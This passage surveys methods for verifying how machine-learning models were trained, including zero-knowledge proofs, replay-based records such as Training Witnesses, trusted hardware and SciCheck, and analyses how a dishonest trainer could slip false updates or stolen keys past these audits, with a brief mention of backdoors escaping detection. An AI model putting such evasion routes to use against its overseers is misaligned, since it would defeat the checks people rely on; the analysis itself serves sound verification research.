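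Some operations, such as an activation function that replaces every negative number with zero, are not sums of products. For these, the prover shows that each input-output pair appears in a public table of permitted pairs. Liang and colleagues have the verifier rebuild the table, because a prover who could choose it could substitute a different function.

### Hiding the weights

A polynomial encodes the weights, and in the last step of the sum-check the verifier needs its value at a random point. The trainer uses a polynomial commitment, which fixes the weights in advance and lets the trainer prove the polynomial's value at any one point. With an ordinary hash of the weights, the verifier would need all the weights to check the value.

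In the version that Liang and colleagues use, the commitment to a row of weights w₁ to wₙ is

C = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₙgₙ + ρh

where g₁ to gₙ and h are public points on an elliptic curve and ρ is a secret random number. Finding a different row with the same commitment would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. The commitments also add up: the sum of two rows' commitments is a commitment to the sum of the rows. The verifier can therefore combine the rows as the random point requires without seeing any of them.

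The random term ρh prevents anyone from using the commitment to confirm a guess about the weights. Once the trainer has rounded the weights, each has only a limited number of possible values. Without ρh, someone who suspected that a row had particular values could compute the commitment for those values and compare it with the trainer's.

The numbers the prover sends during the sum-check also leak information, because each gives an equation that the private numbers must satisfy. Liang and colleagues hide the numbers being sent by adding random polynomials. *Sable* (2026), which describes a system for proving that a language model computed its answers exactly, does not hide them in its main proof. It estimates that repeated proofs of this sort would leak private weights after about 20,000 uses, so for now the system suits models whose weights are public.

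### One proof for many steps

If each training step had its own separate proof, the verifier's work would grow with the length of the run. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by making each proof also show that the previous one is valid.

A verifier can check a whole chain of training steps by checking only the last proof. This is possible because checking a proof is itself a short computation, and the trainer can prove that it carried out this computation. The proof for step 2 shows that step 2 is correct, that it started from the weights committed after step 1, and that the proof for step 1 was valid. The proof for step 3 covers step 3 and the proof for step 2 in the same way, and so on, so the last proof covers every step.

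Kaizen's final proof is 1.63 megabytes, and the verifier checks it in 130 milliseconds, regardless of the number of training steps, which the trainer doesn't have to set in advance. Unlike a spot-check, such a proof covers every step, so one false step is as hard to hide as many.

### Why training is expensive to prove

Proving a training step takes more work than proving that a model produced an answer. For every matrix product in the forward pass, the backward pass needs two more to compute the gradients for the layer's weights and input. The optimizer then updates the weights, and Adam, a common optimizer, uses square roots and divisions to do so.

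Non-linear functions account for a large share of proving time. Liang and colleagues found that in the forward pass of language models, softmax, the function that turns scores into proportions that add up to 1, took 56% to 64% of the proving time. The large matrix products outside the attention mechanism took only 4 to 6 seconds out of 41 to 59, because the sum-check handles them efficiently.

Most proof systems also need whole numbers. They multiply every number by a fixed scale and round it, so with a scale of 65,536, the weight 0.3 becomes 19,661. The product of two such numbers contains the scale twice, so the system has to divide and round again, then prove that it rounded correctly. Training makes this harder because updates can be tiny. If the gradient is 0.01 and the learning rate is 0.00001, the update is 0.0000001, which rounds to zero at this scale. A larger scale preserves the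 update but makes the tables and range checks require more computation.

With whole numbers, the order of addition doesn't affect the result, so honest machines always agree and the verifier doesn't have to allow for small differences. But ordinary training uses floating-point numbers, so the proof then describes a different computation. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang accept this difference for checking a model's answers but not for training, where they want to show which operations the processors actually performed.

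All these costs recur at every step. A trainer who combines the proofs saves the verifier's time, but still has to prove each step.

### From logistic regression to deep networks

The first practical proofs of training covered logistic regression, a very simple model. In *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (2023), Garg, Goel and colleagues proved that a committed logistic regression model came from running a stated algorithm on a committed dataset. Logistic regression multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and turns the total into a probability. It has no hidden layers, so training it doesn't require passing gradients back between layers. For a model with about 1,000 weights, Liang and colleagues list times of just over an hour to make the commitments, ten minutes to generate the proof, and 30 seconds to verify it. The proof is 350 megabytes.

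Kaizen extended such proofs to deep networks. Abbaszadeh and colleagues tested it on VGG-11, an image-recognition network with ten million weights, using batches of 16 images. The July 2024 revision of *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* reports that Kaizen took 15 minutes per step, which agrees with the 882 seconds in Liang and colleagues' comparison. This figure supersedes the 22 minutes reported in the first version, from February 2024.

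At 882 seconds per step, 10,000 steps take about 102 days. Liang and colleagues list another 218 seconds for commitments. If the trainer needs commitments at every step, the total rises to 127 days.

Ten thousand steps is a short run, covering a set of 50,000 images just over three times with batches of 16. The ResNets in the proof-of-learning experiments were trained for 200 passes over a set of that size. At the same batch size, that would take 625,000 steps and more than 17 years of proving. The revised version of Kaizen can combine proofs in a tree, which should let several machines work on different steps at once and shorten the wait, though it would not reduce the total work.

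The first version also reported that Kaizen was 43 times faster than general-purpose methods of combining proofs and used at least 224 times less memory. The revision lowered these figures to 24 and 27.

### Fine-tuning language models

Fine-tuning needs far fewer steps than training from scratch, and a method called LoRA also reduces the number of weights that change. It keeps the original weights fixed and trains two narrow matrices for each large one. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a LoRA rank of 8, it trains about 65,000 weights instead of 16.8 million. The proof still has to cover the calculations with the original weights, because the gradients depend on them.

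*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports that the VeriLoRA system takes 122 to 249 seconds to prove one LoRA step for models with 3 to 13 billion weights. Proving the step takes about a thousand times as long as running it. The trainer also needs 156 to 554 seconds for commitments.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, October 2025) reports a much faster system that also covers more of the training process. The trainer commits to a list of the data sources, their licences, and quotas for how much of each source it may use. The proof is supposed to show that the trainer started from a public model, drew its batches according to the rules, and updated the weights correctly with AdamW, a variant of Adam. The trainer can keep secret which examples it drew. The system combines the proofs for all the steps into a file of about 4 to 6 megabytes, which takes less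 than 200 milliseconds to check.

The table shows how long 10,000 steps would take at the reported speeds, without the separately listed commitments.

| System | What it proves | Reported time per step | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | Training all weights of a ten-million-weight network | 882 s | 102 days |
| VeriLoRA | LoRA fine-tuning, 3 to 13 billion weights | 122–249 s | 14–29 days |
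| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | LoRA fine-tuning | 16.8–31.2 s | 2–4 days |

The last row needs independent confirmation. Akgül and colleagues' abstract gives the text length, 2,048 tokens, but not the model size or the hardware. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, an earlier system, zkLLM, took 803 seconds to prove just the forward pass of a model with 13 billion weights on a text of that length. Proving a full training step in 17 to 31 seconds would therefore require a much smaller model or a much faster method.

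Akgül and colleagues also report that their tests found no violations of the data quotas and no measurable leak of which examples the trainer drew. These are odd results to present as measurements, because a sound proof should make it practically impossible to pass with a violated quota, and a zero-knowledge proof should hide the examples by design. Tests can reveal a faulty implementation but can't establish either property. The related work section also includes several paragraphs on Wi-Fi sensing and breathing monitors, which have little to do with proofs of training. The reported speeds may still be right, but they are too uncertain to use for planning.

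Converting the model to whole numbers affected it only slightly. Akgül and colleagues report that perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts text, rose by 2% to 3%.

### Proving a score instead of the training

Liang and colleagues avoid the computation needed to prove training steps by instead proving how well a committed model predicts texts that an auditor chooses after the commitment. They call this a proof of training, although it does not cover any of the training itself.

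The auditor first decides what to measure and what range of results to accept. The auditor reveals the test texts only after the trainer has committed to the weights, so the trainer can't adjust the weights to suit them. The trainer then runs the model on the texts and proves that the reported loss is correct. The same method can test fairness by comparing the losses on texts about two groups of people. It can also check how likely the model is to refuse harmful requests, or whether its loss on one text is suspiciously low, which would suggest that it has memorised the text.

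The proof takes the same amount of work whether the model went through a thousand training steps or a million. For four models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, Liang and colleagues report that proving took 41 to 59 seconds on one A100 processor and verification took less than half a second. For a model with 13 billion weights, proving took 131 seconds.

These times cover only the operations that Liang and colleagues implemented and measured. They timed them separately on made-up numbers of the right dimensions, estimated some of the non-linear costs from measurements at other sizes, and added up the results. A complete proof for a real model could take longer. Committing to the weights takes another 124 to 142 seconds per billion weights, or about half an hour for the largest model, but the trainer can reuse the commitment in later audits.

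Each of these times also covers only one text of 512 tokens, which is too little for many audits. Liang and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on biomedical texts lowered a model's average loss on such texts from 1.32 to 0.99. If the losses on individual tokens have a standard deviation of 2.5, the average over 512 independent tokens has a standard error of 0.11, a third of that improvement. Tokens in one text are not independent, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. An auditor who wanted 100 texts from the largest model would wait about three and a half hours for the proofs.

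Liang and colleagues compare their times with Kaizen's 882 seconds for one step of a much smaller network. The comparison shows that proving a model's score takes much less work than proving how it was trained, but it does not mean that the new system can replace Kaizen. A thief could commit to stolen weights and prove an excellent score. A developer could do the same with a model trained on forbidden data or with ten times as much computation as it reported. A backdoor would also go unnoticed unless the auditor's texts happened to trigger it.

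A model's score may be enough for a buyer who only wants to know how well the model works. The buyer in Shafer's lecture wants to know whether the model is close to the best in its class, which a score doesn't show. In Shafer's protocol for certain classes, the seller also sends a simplified description of how the data are distributed, and the buyer tests that description against fresh examples.

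The auditor also has to make sure customers get the model it tested. The proof covers a copy of the weights rounded to whole numbers, but the company may run a floating-point version. Someone would have to show that the two versions behave alike and that the company uses the committed weights.

### A proposal for the largest training runs

In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues proposed a way to verify the training of models with hundreds of billions of weights. They cite an estimate that existing zero-knowledge methods would multiply the work of training by about 500,000. They estimate that the trainer's overhead with their own method could be 2% to 10%.

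Before training, the trainer publishes a hash that commits it to the model's design, dataset and starting weights. During training, its processors hash six intermediate results per layer at every step. The auditor also attaches devices to the network that record hashes of the data passing between machines, so the trainer cannot simply invent a consistent set of records. The auditor then picks a step, and the trainer reruns it on its own machines and proves that a random selection of the results is correct and matches the hashes. The proof reproduces the processor's floating-point arithmetic, including its rounding, and keeps the model's design secret.

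For each matrix product it examines, the auditor picks 4,605 entries. If at least 1% of the entries are wrong, the probability of missing all of them is about 10⁻²⁰. But if only one entry is wrong in a 10,000 × 10,000 matrix, the auditor has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of finding it. Freivalds' check would almost certainly catch it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would like to use a similar check, but they list extending it to floating-point arithmetic as an open problem.

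This sampling accounts for most of the expected savings. Checking only 4,605 entries of a 10,000 × 10,000 matrix reduces the work by a factor of about 22,000. The proof system's specialised floating-point components contribute another factor of about 11. The proposal is therefore closer to a spot-check that protects private data than to Kaizen's proof of every step, and it can miss a single false step.

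The estimate of 2% to 10% combines measurements on small systems with assumptions. In a test on eight processors, making them produce identical results on every run slowed the training of a model with seven billion weights by 1.6% to 8.2%. The estimate adds 0.5% to 1.5% for hashing, but this assumes a faster program than the existing one, which adds 1.6% to 3.3%. With the measured figures, the total would be about 3% to 12%. The original estimate also assumes one way of dividing the model among processors. Another common way, tensor parallelism, loses 64% to 89% of its communication speed when results have to be repeatable. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose new software to avoid this loss. They estimate that generating the proofs would take only a fraction of a percent of the training budget.

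They think a deployable proof of concept could be ready in about 36 months, or by the middle of 2029, compared with six to ten years for special verification chips. The schedule depends on progress on 13 open problems. They consider the riskiest to be a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass for a network with at least a million weights, and they write that nobody has demonstrated one. Kaizen did this for ten million weights using whole numbers, so their claim can only be true of floating-point training. If the floating-point version turned out to be impossible, they would have to redesign the protocol.

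The proposal does not yet cover reinforcement learning, training spread over several data centres, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so the method could not have settled the dispute over its training cost.

One intended use of these proofs is to enforce limits on computation. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, but regulators rely on developers to report the number. In the proposal, the developer declares a maximum in advance, and each step's proof adds that step's operations to a running total and shows that the total is still below the maximum. The total includes only the declared run, so it would not include further training of the finished weights on machines that the auditor didn't know about.

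### What a perfect proof leaves open

Even if someone solved all these problems and could prove every step of a large training run with no extra computation, the proof would show only that the stated program turned the committed data into the released weights. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of cryptography and machine learning, separates doubt about that computation from two other reasons for distrust: the data may be wrong, and the program may not do what people want.

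They illustrate the first problem with a program that fetches a weather report. A cryptographic system can confirm that the report came from a particular website, but not that it was raining. Similarly, Akgül and colleagues' proof can show that a trainer kept to its quotas for each licence, but not that the listed licences are correct. If someone labelled a thousand tumours as healthy tissue before the trainer committed to the data, a perfect proof would certify that the model learned from those labels.

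Allen and colleagues illustrate the second problem with a driver who wants a self-driving car to stop at stop signs. A proof that the car's program ran correctly does not help if the program fails to recognise the signs. Similarly, a training program can run exactly as written and still be a poor choice. It may optimise a measure that has little to do with what users need. It may also split the data so that test questions end up in the training set, which would make the test score misleading even if every calculation behind it was correct.

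Keeping the data private makes mistakes such as wrong labels harder to find. A verifier who replays a segment sees its examples and may notice the wrong labels, while a verifier who checks a zero-knowledge proof learns only that the hidden examples match the commitment. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest adding proofs about the data, such as a proof that a public classifier flags less than a certain share of a random sample. This would confirm the classifier's output on the hidden examples, but an outsider would still need to know how often the classifier is wrong on data of that kind.

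## Training Witnesses: fingerprints at every step and occasional replay

Readers of machine-learning papers usually have to trust the author's account of a training run they cannot afford to repeat. In *Training Witnesses*, published in September 2026, Liu and Sharma ask authors to supply evidence that others can check without retraining the model. They write that one conference received 60,000 submissions this year, far more than reviewers could reproduce.

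The Witnesses system adds a recording program to the training run. The program replays about 1% of the updates during training, on the trainer's own processors, whereas in proof-of-learning the verifier replays segments from stored checkpoints after training has ended. The trainer therefore doesn't have to store checkpoints for the verifier, and the verifier doesn't need a graphics processor. Each replay also uses the same hardware as the original update, which avoids the differences between processors that caused problems for earlier systems. But the verifier has to trust a program running on a machine that the trainer controls.

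### What the program records

The record begins with hashes of the starting weights, the optimizer state and the code that performs each update. It also contains a number valid for only one attempt, so the trainer can't train repeatedly and submit the most favorable record. For every update, the program does the following.

1. It records fingerprints of the weights and the optimizer state, and hashes of the batch.
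2. The trainer's code performs the update, and the program records fingerprints of the result.
3. The program computes a random-looking number from these entries, the previous entry and a secret. If the number is below the replay rate, it repeats the update.
4. After a replay, it compares the fingerprint of the weights, the whole optimizer state and one randomly chosen weight with the originals.
5. It signs the new entry together with a hash of the previous one, using a key that it never uses again.

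The hashes link the entries into a chain, so changing or removing an entry later would break the links. The trainer learns whether the program will replay an update only after committing to the result.

Fingerprints and replays catch different kinds of cheating. If the trainer secretly trains on extra data between two recorded updates, the fingerprint at the start of the second won't match the one at the end of the first. If the trainer adds the data within a recorded update, the fingerprints still match, and only a replay can expose the addition.

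### Projecting the weights

Hashing billions of weights after every update would slow training down, so the program first reduces each row of a weight matrix to a few numbers. It multiplies the row θ, which has n weights, by a fixed random matrix Q with n rows and l columns:

r = θQ

If n is 1,000 and l is 10, the program only has to hash 10 numbers per row. These numbers are called a projection of the row.

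Suppose a row has three weights and Q has one column, (2, 3, 6)/7. Changing any single weight changes the projection, but a cheat can leave it unchanged by altering two or more, for example by adding 3 to the first and subtracting 2 from the second, because 2 × 3 − 3 × 2 = 0.

With l columns, a hidden change must satisfy l such equations at once. Because Q is random, no change to l or fewer weights in a row can satisfy them all. A false update must therefore either change the projection or alter at least l + 1 weights in some row (11 in the example with 1,000). The more weights it alters, the more likely the program is to compare one of them during a replay.

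The matrix Q is public so that a verifier can later project a published checkpoint and look for the result in the record. For the optimizer state, the program uses a hash with secret random multipliers that it discards afterwards. Each round of this hash has at most a 50% chance of missing a difference, so the chance that 20 rounds all miss it is at most one in a million.

### What the theorems guarantee

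The theorem that an honest record always passes (completeness) assumes that replaying an update gives exactly the same result. To save memory, the implementation recovers the earlier weights by subtracting the latest update from the current ones, and rounding can make the recovered weights slightly inexact. The experiments treat two projections as equal if they differ by less than about one part in 100,000.

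By the soundness theorem, a record with at least k false updates passes with probability at most εᵏ, where ε is an upper bound on the chance that one false update goes undetected. If every replay of a false update exposed it, ε would be 1 − p, where p is the replay rate, which gives the spot-check formula again. With p = 1%, a record with 460 false updates would pass 1% of the time.

But the bound that Liu and Sharma prove is much weaker. For a large model it is approximately

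ε = 1 − p × g / N

where N is the number of weights in the model and g is the smallest number that a hidden change must alter. The reason is that a replay compares only one individual weight. If a false update alters 11 out of 100 million weights without affecting the projection or the optimizer state, the chance of catching it is about one in a billion. Even a million such updates would have a 99.9% chance of passing. Changes this small may be harmless, but the theorem does not show that they are.

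An ordinary false update, such as one that uses undeclared data, changes most of the weights and therefore the projection, so a replay will almost certainly expose it. But a single false update has only a 1% chance of being replayed, and one is enough to substitute a different model. The record can optionally include the model's scores for the most likely next tokens in each batch, which might reveal the substitution.

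Liu and Sharma argue that someone cheating would need about 100 full training runs to get one that passes. That estimate holds only if about 460 updates are false. Someone who falsifies one update will probably pass on the first attempt.

### Tests on models with up to two billion weights

To measure detection, Liu and Sharma replaced, added or removed training sequences while the program replayed 1% of the updates. The detection rates closely matched their theoretical estimates, and detection was nearly certain for the amounts of data that known poisoning attacks require. Witnesses also detected added data much more reliably than Choi and colleagues' overfitting test, which cannot check for texts that the trainer didn't declare. But these attacks spread the false data evenly over the run. If an attacker put it all into one update, there would be only a 1% chance that the program would replay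 that update.

Liu and Sharma also tried to alter a finished model with 100 million weights without changing its projections. They adjusted the weights so that the model's outputs changed on one set of short texts but stayed nearly the same on another, using only adjustments that would leave the projections unchanged in exact arithmetic. The projections still revealed every altered model they report, probably because rounding errors accumulated. An attacker who used more precise arithmetic might avoid these errors. For checkpoints that the trainer publishes, the record also contains an ordinary hash of all the weights, which reveals any substitution.

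Liu and Sharma trained their largest model, which had 2.02 billion weights, on two Nvidia H100 processors. With Witnesses, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. In a short test with a smaller model, the training loss was identical with and without the system.

Most of the extra time goes into copying the optimizer state off the GPU and writing the record. The program can copy the state while GPUs are exchanging data, so the system works best when training is spread over several GPUs. It can also copy the state less often and check updates in between by rerunning training from the last copy. If copying takes as long as one training step and the program replays 1% of the updates, the total work is lowest with a copy every 14 updates.

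Two processors is still far fewer than the 2,048 that DeepSeek used for V3. Liu and Sharma measured the overhead for models with 100 million to 2 billion weights and expect the trend to continue at larger sizes.

The verifier mainly checks signatures and hashes, which one core of a server processor can handle. It can read the record as a stream, so it needs little memory however long the run was. But the checking time and the size of the record grow with the length of the run. The record contains a hash for nearly every token, so at 8 bytes per hash, a run on 40 billion tokens would produce about 320 gigabytes of these hashes alone.

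### Hiding a key on the trainer's machine

All these guarantees fail if the trainer can read the recording program's secrets or use its code to sign invented entries. The fast version of Witnesses relies on obfuscation, which means rewriting a program so that people who have a copy cannot figure out how it works.

Hiding a cryptographic key in this way is called white-box cryptography. *How Not to Protect Your IP* (2021) distinguishes two goals: preventing attackers from extracting the key, and preventing them from copying the code that uses it and running that code elsewhere. A program that achieves only the first goal may offer no security, since an attacker who can run the signing code doesn't need the key.

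Attempts to hide signing keys have a poor record. At the 2021 WhibOx contest, developers submitted programs containing a hidden key for a standard digital signature, and other contestants tried to extract it. According to *How Not to Protect Your IP*, attackers broke every submission within two days. At the 2024 contest, the winning attackers broke 46 programs. *ECDSA White-Box Implementations*, which two of the 2021 teams wrote together, notes that little research has been published on how to design such programs.

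Training Witnesses may be harder to attack than the contest entries because it changes its signing key after every update. But it signs the start of each record with a permanent key. Someone who extracted that key could presumably sign a whole record without doing any training, and could share the key with others.

Liu and Sharma tested the program's resistance to cheating by asking Kimi K3, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to produce a valid record that omitted some of the training data. The model had not succeeded after eight hours. They acknowledge that this was no substitute for a professional security audit, and a dishonest trainer could spend far longer on the problem.

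The trainer's code also shares a Python process with parts of the recording program. The program checks for tampering, but Liu and Sharma call this only a best-effort defence. They assume the trainer has an ordinary user's access. A trainer who owns the machine could also replace the operating system or the graphics driver, and might use this to falsify the replays.

The stricter version replaces obfuscation with a cryptographic proof that the recording program ran correctly. The measured overheads do not apply to this version. The proof would also have to cover the replayed updates to rule out invented replays. In VeriLoRA, proving a fine-tuning step took about a thousand times as long as running it. At that rate, proving 1% of the updates would take ten times as long as the training.

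### Trusting the chip maker instead

A trusted execution environment could protect the recording program without either method. It is a processor feature that isolates a program from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. When the program starts, the chip hashes it and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. A verifier can then confirm from a distance which program is running, a step called remote attestation. The verifier no longer depends on obfuscation but has to trust the manufacturer and rely on the chip's keys staying secret.

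In *PAL*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) use this approach to certify training directly, with protected Intel and Nvidia processors. The system hashes the data, the original model and the result, and the Intel chip signs the hashes. Because every step runs inside the protected environment, the verifier needs no replays and avoids the 99% chance of missing a single false update. They report that certification adds less than 11% to the running time of common operations.

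Running a computer in protected mode also takes extra time. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured a training slowdown of 10% to 13% on eight processors, all of it from encrypting the data sent between them. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in the technology, and they did not test its security.

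The security of trusted hardware depends on who has physical access to it. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extracted signing keys from fully updated machines to which they had physical access. Intel and AMD consider this attack out of scope, but a trainer with its own machines has the same access. Trusted hardware is therefore more convincing when the trainer rents machines from a cloud provider, although the verifier must then trust the provider too. Allen and colleagues describe the main commercial services of this kind as joint products of chip makers and cloud operators.

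Many older graphics processors have no protected mode. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), a paper on training methods that add noise to protect people's privacy, suggests pairing an ordinary graphics processor with a protected central processor. The central processor holds the model and the optimizer state, sends the gradient calculations to the graphics processor, and recomputes a random sample of the results. A similar arrangement could replace the obfuscated program in Witnesses, although it would still miss some false updates.

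### Searching the record for test questions

The data hashes are meant to expose test contamination, which occurs when a model trains on questions later used to test it. The recording program hashes every sequence of L consecutive tokens in a batch. Suppose L is 3 and the tokens are 4, 7, 2 and 9. With a multiplier of 10, the two hashes are 472 and 729. To get the second hash from the first, the program removes the 4, multiplies by 10 and adds the 9. In practice it uses much larger numbers and keeps only the remainder after division by a large prime.

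A reader who suspects contamination can hash part of a test question and search the record for that hash. A match means the declared training data almost certainly contained that text. If there is no match, the data did not contain that exact sequence, provided the record is complete and the passage is at least L tokens long.

The model may still have learned the answer from a reworded or translated question, which would have different hashes. The trainer could also have trained the model on the test before starting the record. Liu and Sharma make no guarantee about the starting weights, because they want the system to work for fine-tuning. They assume that the verifier, who has a copy of those weights, would find any large amount of hidden information by inspecting them. This seems optimistic for a network with billions of weights. For training from scratch, the trainer could instead generate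 the starting weights from a public random seed.

The trainer could also hide the questions in the code that performs the updates. Witnesses measures the size of this code to prevent the trainer from hiding a dataset there, but does not require the trainer to publish the code. A thousand short questions take up only a few hundred kilobytes, so the size limit would have to be strict.

Liu and Sharma describe the record as privacy-preserving, but the hashes seem to reveal the training text. In the example, 729 − 10 × 472 = −3,991, which is 9 − 4 × 1,000. The two hashes therefore reveal the token that left the sequence, 4, and the one that joined it, 9. With a large enough prime, usually only one pair of tokens still fits. Anyone who can search the record must know the multiplier and the prime, so they could apparently reconstruct the text.

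### What the leaderboard certifies

Liu and Sharma have also built a public leaderboard. Trainers send their records to a website, which checks them and compares the data hashes with those of known datasets. It displays how much of the training text it has identified and where that text came from. The website stores the hashes in a Bloom filter, a compact index that never misses a stored hash but occasionally reports a match for one that was never stored, so a match is worth confirming in the full record.

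If the recording program is secure, a certified entry is evidence that the model came from the recorded run. It does not certify the model's test score. The record can include the test questions and the model's answers, but the website does not check whether the answers were marked correctly. The website also lists unverified runs, for which readers have to trust the trainer.

Certified runs could give researchers shared baselines for comparing new methods. But they would not show whether a researcher spent as much effort tuning the baseline as the new method.

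For small experiments, repeating the run is simpler than certifying it and provides more information. On Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, a user called vineeth98 runs a leaderboard for how quickly a small language model can be fine-tuned to solve 57% of a set of maths problems. The baseline took 11 minutes and 57 seconds, and a later entry took 1 minute and 44 seconds. Before a record counts, vineeth98 repeats the run three times on identical hardware with new random seeds. Three repeats of the baseline take about 36 minutes on one processor. They also help show whether the result depended on a lucky seed, which a certificate for a single run cannot do.

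## SciCheck: verifying training runs inside a scientific workflow

In the Witnesses system, the trainer does the work of producing evidence. In SciCheck, Nguyen and colleagues give most of the work to a second scientist, the verifier, who trains a network under the same plan and compares the two runs. They designed it for research projects in which several groups build on each other's results. So far they have tested it on networks with up to about 500,000 weights.

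### Posting a plan for each attempt

SciCheck assumes a public ledger like the one Hoopes, Hardy and colleagues describe in *SciLedger*. The ledger is a blockchain, a list of records linked by hashes so that nobody can change an old one unnoticed. A team first posts all the tasks in its project and the scientists allowed to do them. It then adds a record for each finished task once a panel of other scientists has approved it. If the team later has to redo a task, the old record stays on the ledger, marked as invalid.

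Training doesn't fit this scheme, because a scientist rarely knows the best network design or settings before trying some out. In SciCheck, the team fixes only a few things in advance, such as the dataset and what the finished model must achieve. The scientist experiments in private and then posts a blueprint with the dataset, network design, settings and training procedure for a single run. If the verifier rejects that run, or the model isn't good enough, the scientist goes back to experimenting and posts another blueprint. The ledger keeps every blueprint with its verdict.

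SciCheck compares statistics that should look similar in any honest run, and replays short segments from the scientist's own checkpoints. The verifier can't train once and compare the final weights, because honest runs from different random starts end at different weights.

### Gradient statistics as evidence

Both scientists record 15 or 16 numbers for every batch, including the loss, the length of the gradient and the share of its entries that are positive. None of these numbers refers to a particular weight, so they can be compared between networks that started from different weights.

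One of them, the effective signal, measures how strongly the entries of the gradient agree in sign:

η = (mean of the entries)² / (mean of the squared entries)

If ten entries all equal 1, η is 1. If a cheat reverses the sign of one entry, the mean falls to 0.8, the mean square stays at 1, and η drops to 0.64. Reversing three signs lowers η to 0.16, and reversing five lowers it to 0. In general, reversing a random share s of the signs multiplies η by about (1 − 2s)².

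The verifier rejects a submitted run if its average η is below 40% of the average in the verifier's own training run, called the reference run. By the formula, this test should catch a scientist who reverses more than about 14% to 18% of the signs, depending on the type of network. In the experiments, it caught every run with 30% or 50% of the signs reversed. With 10% reversed, it caught none of the runs for two types of network and 29% for the third.

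The verifier trains a second network, an Anomaly Transformer, on the statistics from the reference run. This network learns what normal stretches of 30 steps look like and scores how unusual each step of the submitted run is. The verifier sets a score limit that only 1% of steps in a held-out part of the reference run exceed, and rejects a submission if more than 30% of its steps exceed that limit. Another test looks for statistics that nearly repeat those from exactly one epoch earlier, which would suggest copying.

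Unlike the ensemble tests for climate models, this method uses a single reference run to represent honest runs. Nguyen and colleagues aimed to set the limits so that the statistical tests would reject fewer than 5% of honest runs. With new reference runs, the tests rejected 5.2% to 9.6% on average, mostly because one reference run for each type of network was unusual. They suggest using several reference runs, which would require more computation.

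The scientist also supplies the statistics, so someone who copied them from a separate honest run would pass. Nguyen and colleagues propose that the verifier recompute the statistics for each replayed segment and compare them with the submitted ones. Until someone adds this, the statistics seem more useful for catching honest mistakes than fraud.

### Replaying segments one epoch at a time

The scientist divides the run into segments of 50 steps and, after each epoch, posts the root of a Merkle tree over that epoch's checkpoints. A random draw then picks the segments the verifier will replay. The scientist keeps the checkpoints for those segments and deletes the rest. For a simple network with 300,000 weights, this reduced peak storage from 2,312 to 140 megabytes.

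The verifier replays ten segments in all, and for each one calculates

error = (distance from replayed end to recorded end) / (distance from start to replayed end)

Dividing by the distance travelled has much the same effect as the relative tolerance Fang and colleagues proposed for proof-of-learning. If a forger records the same weights at both ends of a segment, the error is 1.

The verifier sets the tolerance at ten times the largest error found when replaying segments of the reference run. For image-recognition networks, whose calculations are not exactly repeatable on graphics processors, this gave tolerances of up to 0.84. In one test, a forger stopped training 35 steps into a 50-step segment. The error was 0.58 and the tolerance 0.65, so the segment passed. If weights move roughly like a random walk, skipping a share x of the steps produces an error of about √x, or 0.55 here. By this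 estimate, a tolerance of 0.84 would let a scientist skip about two thirds of the steps in every segment. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test forgers who design their records to pass the replays.

They also point out a weakness in drawing segments after each epoch. The scientist knows there will be ten draws and sees each one as training proceeds, so can invent the rest of the run without risk once all ten have come up. On average, the last of ten random draws comes ten elevenths of the way through, which leaves about two of the 25 epochs unchecked. In roughly one run in ten, the last five epochs go unchecked.

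Arms inspectors face the same problem. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyses a contest between an inspector with a limited number of visits and someone who might, for example, divert nuclear material. The person under inspection can count the visits and break the rules freely after the last one.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest drawing each segment independently with the same small probability. The number of replays would then vary around ten, and earlier draws couldn't be used to predict later ones. A run with a tenth of its segments invented would pass about 37% of the time, compared with 35% for exactly ten draws. But a scientist who saw a false segment drawn could still abandon the run and post a new blueprint. The old blueprint would remain on the ledger, so readers would need to be suspicious of unfinished attempts.

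The experiments did not include a ledger, and the program drew all the segments at the start of each run. This did not affect the tested forgeries, because none of them depended on the draws.

### What each layer caught

Nguyen and colleagues used three types of network, each in three sizes of about 100,000, 300,000 and 500,000 weights. They trained a fully connected network to pick out particle collisions of interest, a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs, and an autoencoder to compress and reconstruct handwritten digits. The main experiment had 1,620 submitted runs, and another 1,080 tested the effect of changing the reference run.

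The dishonest scientists reversed 10%, 30% or 50% of the gradient signs, corrupted that share of the training examples, or stopped training early and skipped that share of the steps. Those who stopped early made up the missing statistics by repeating those from their last real epoch with a little noise added.

The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of dishonest runs that the verifier rejects with the share of rejected runs that are dishonest. A perfect score is 1. Each score is based on five dishonest runs and 15 honest ones, so a verifier that rejected every run would score 0.40.

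| Method | Fully connected | Convolutional | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics and replays | 0.966 | 0.906 | 0.976 |
| Replays only | 0.966 | 0.922 | 0.976 |
| Statistics only, original limits | 0.278 | 0.411 | 0.315 |
| Statistics only, tuned limits | 0.558 | 0.433 | 0.609 |

Nearly all of the accuracy comes from the replays, which caught every run with reversed signs or corrupted examples because this kind of cheating affects every segment. The statistics caught no additional cheats overall, and they lowered the score for the convolutional network by rejecting honest runs.

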